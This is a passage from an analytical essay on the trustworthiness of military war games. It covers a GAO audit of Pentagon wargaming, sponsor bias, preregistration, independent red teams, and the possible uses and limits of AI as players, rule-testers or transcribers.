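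CSIS's public games about an invasion of Taiwan provide a partial check. After running them, Cancian and colleagues recommended capping the number of the Marines' new island regiments. But the games offer little evidence on whether the Marines should have kept their tanks, since the critics were mostly concerned about wars elsewhere.

A war game couldn't fully resolve that concern, even if all its records were public. Suppose the new force does better in every Pacific scenario and the old one does better in every land war elsewhere. The choice then depends on how likely and how serious each war would be, which is a judgement for the commandant, the Pentagon's civilian leaders and Congress. The public record supports the conclusion that war games influenced the redesign, but it doesn't show that they justified the cuts or that anyone rigged the games.

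### Who can see the results

Even officials with clearances often can't compare games freely, which makes secrecy a bigger problem. GAO's 2023 audit found that the Pentagon kept records in separate systems that didn't share data. Organisations didn't tell one another about games they were planning. None of the five military services had standard education or qualifications for the people who ran games, and the Pentagon had never assessed the risks of relying on outside providers.

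The Pentagon agreed with all ten of GAO's recommendations. GAO has closed three of them, all on training. The Navy now has standard qualifications for the people who direct, develop and analyse its games, an agreement for intelligence support in playing the adversary, and a two-week introductory course offered twice a year. The Air Force and the Space Force have also set educational standards. The equivalent recommendations for the Army and the Marine Corps remain open. The Marine Corps said its new war gaming centre in Quantico would standardise qualifications, but as of December 2025 it had not given GAO an update.

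All five recommendations that require the whole department to act are also open:

| What GAO recommended | What the Pentagon promised | Position in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the use of internal and outside providers | A study by the National Defense University | No update |
| Fix the problems that the assessment finds | Action from 2024 | No update |
| Share game data under common standards | A study by the Institute for Defense Analyses | No update |
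| Choose an organisation to keep a master calendar of games | A decision after the data study | No update |
| Require organisations to report planned games | Guidance after the calendar has an owner | No update |

A service can write a training course on its own, but sharing data requires one office to let another see games that went badly, and few offices have much reason to do so. Reddie (2024) lists "cloistered" data among the main problems of war gaming and says that organisations often treat their game designs as intellectual property. A contractor may therefore keep the rules private for commercial reasons even when nothing in them is classified.

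Sponsors' interests make this worse. Goldblum and Reddie warn that adjudicators can push a game towards a result that justifies the sponsor's programme. Rubel argues that even honest contractors have a reason not to press unwelcome findings on a client, because they hope for further work. He prefers academic institutions, including the military's own colleges, as long as nobody can fire the staff for an uncomfortable result.

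Marine Corps University's teachers don't depend on selling the next game, but they belong to the service whose concepts they test. CSIS is outside the military chain of command and publishes its games, but some of its funders sell weapons and AI. These ties are a reason to have another institution, with different sponsors, repeat a game before anyone spends much money based on its findings, though they don't make the findings false.

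### What would make a result more trustworthy

*Preregistration* is a first step that takes little effort. Before play begins, the organisers record their question, the number of games, the main measure and how they will analyse it. They can still report unexpected results, but readers will know that they were unexpected. CSIS's experiment on a rival's AI compared the groups in six ways and found one significant difference. With preregistration, readers would have known whether that comparison was the one the organisers cared about most.

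A register also reveals games whose results were never reported. The master calendar that GAO wants could do this inside the Pentagon, even if it stayed classified. A senior official who receives three favourable reports on an AI system could check whether the sponsor had run only those three games or nine. For this to work, each entry would have to state the game's question before play, and the sponsor must not be able to delete the entry.

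Publishing the rules and data allows outsiders to find mistakes, though it doesn't prevent them. Dark Winter's designers published an article explaining the variables they used, which gave critics something specific to criticize. Reddie and Goldblum released SIGNAL's manual with their results. The Hoover Institution's *Shall We Play a Game?* describes plans for an open archive of war games, which would help researchers compare designs. An archive that depends on voluntary contributions will probably overrepresent games their owners are proud of, so its average result would be a poor guide.

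Repeating a game reduces the effect of luck and unusual players, and varying its assumptions shows which rules matter. Neither helps with a mistake that every run shares. If Dark Winter's designers had run it a hundred times with the same infection rate, the epidemic would have spread too fast every time. Becca Wasser, who ran the gaming lab at the Center for a New American Security, therefore urged the Pentagon to pair game results with other research (Gordon 2023, *Pentagon Needs to Do Better Job of Tracking Wargames, Report Finds*). For the AI air defence, that research would include firing real missiles at the system.

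An independent red player needs protection as well as freedom. Van Riper's criticisms became public only because they leaked. Organisers could instead promise the red commander a signed section in the final report and let the sponsor answer it but not edit it. They should also record each time they overrule Red, and why. But Perla and McGrady warn that even expert red teams are "slaves to their own worldviews", so two red teams with different backgrounds would be better than one, if the sponsor can afford them.

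The most demanding test of war games is to compare them with what later happened. Advocates have some impressive cases. ARI's *Midway to Milliseconds* (2026) credits the US Navy's interwar games with the discovery that aircraft carriers could operate independently of battleships, an idea that proved valuable at Midway. CNAS's *It's Time to Rethink our Wargames* (2020) notes that several pandemic games had foreshadowed both the events of COVID-19 and the government's difficulties with it.

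These cases are hard to interpret because people remember the successes. Between the wars, American officers also played many battles that never took place. If each game turns up ten possible problems and a real war produces a hundred, some will match by chance. A fair comparison would take every game on a subject from a given period, list the main findings before looking at the historical record, and count the misses. It should focus on mechanisms, such as a shortage of bases or a failure of communications, because most games aren't designed to forecast who will win.

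An accurate result also does little good if nobody acts on it. The Navy's interwar games repeatedly indicated that a fleet sailing to relieve the Philippines would need bases on the islands along the way. According to Rubel, the Navy still took many years to drop its plan to sail there directly from Hawaii. CNAS makes the same complaint about the pandemic games. Rubel recommends that the head of the sponsoring organisation hear the results directly from the people who ran the game, before the staff can soften them. This would take very little effort and might have helped more than another round of games.

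### Whether AI would help

AI makes it much cheaper to run a game repeatedly, but some war gamers doubt that their games need repeated runs. An article in War on the Rocks is sceptical about using AI and computer models to decide the outcome of combat, because more precision usually wouldn't produce a better game. It compares people who dismiss games for lacking data to someone who criticises a historian for not using regression analysis.

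The comparison is fair when a game is meant to raise questions, but not when a sponsor cites the outcome as a reason to buy something. A war gamer who claims that a weapon wins most of its battles should count the battles, as a historian would have to.

Removing the human players raises a different objection. On Perla and McGrady's theory, a game between machines has no point as training because nobody gains the experience. In *Might Wargaming be Another Instance Where “Anything You Can Do, AI Can Do Better”?*, Ellison and Shepherd describe war games as immersive thought experiments in which people use what they know to understand an opponent. On that view, a model's usefulness depends on how well it can think the same way. Reddie and colleagues were already worried that older computer simulations could produce "perfect, but perfectly inhuman results".

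Supporters reply that the existing system is unsatisfactory. CSIS calls it "Costly and Opaque", and ARI's imagined game with its missing generals illustrates a practical problem that a model could ease. These are good arguments for trying AI, but they don't show that a model would decide as the missing general would. If the model misrepresents the general, a cheap game is not obviously better than an expensive one with a well-informed substitute.

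Designers can avoid this question by using AI to test a game before people play it. A model could play a draft a thousand times and look for broken rules, such as one that lets a submarine reload at sea or makes a single drone unbeatable. It would only need to try many moves, not resemble a human commander. The designers would then fix the rules before bringing in human players, who are scarce.

AI could also improve the record of a game. Perla and McGrady say it is difficult to capture what happened in a role-playing game, and why, in enough detail to learn from it. Reddie notes that data collection is often incidental, with note-takers writing down what they can. Software that transcribed every room would preserve remarks that nobody thought important at the time, including questions that were awkward for planners. Players might speak more carefully if they knew about the recording, so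 the organisers would have to decide in advance who may read the transcripts, and ensure that the sponsor is not the only one.
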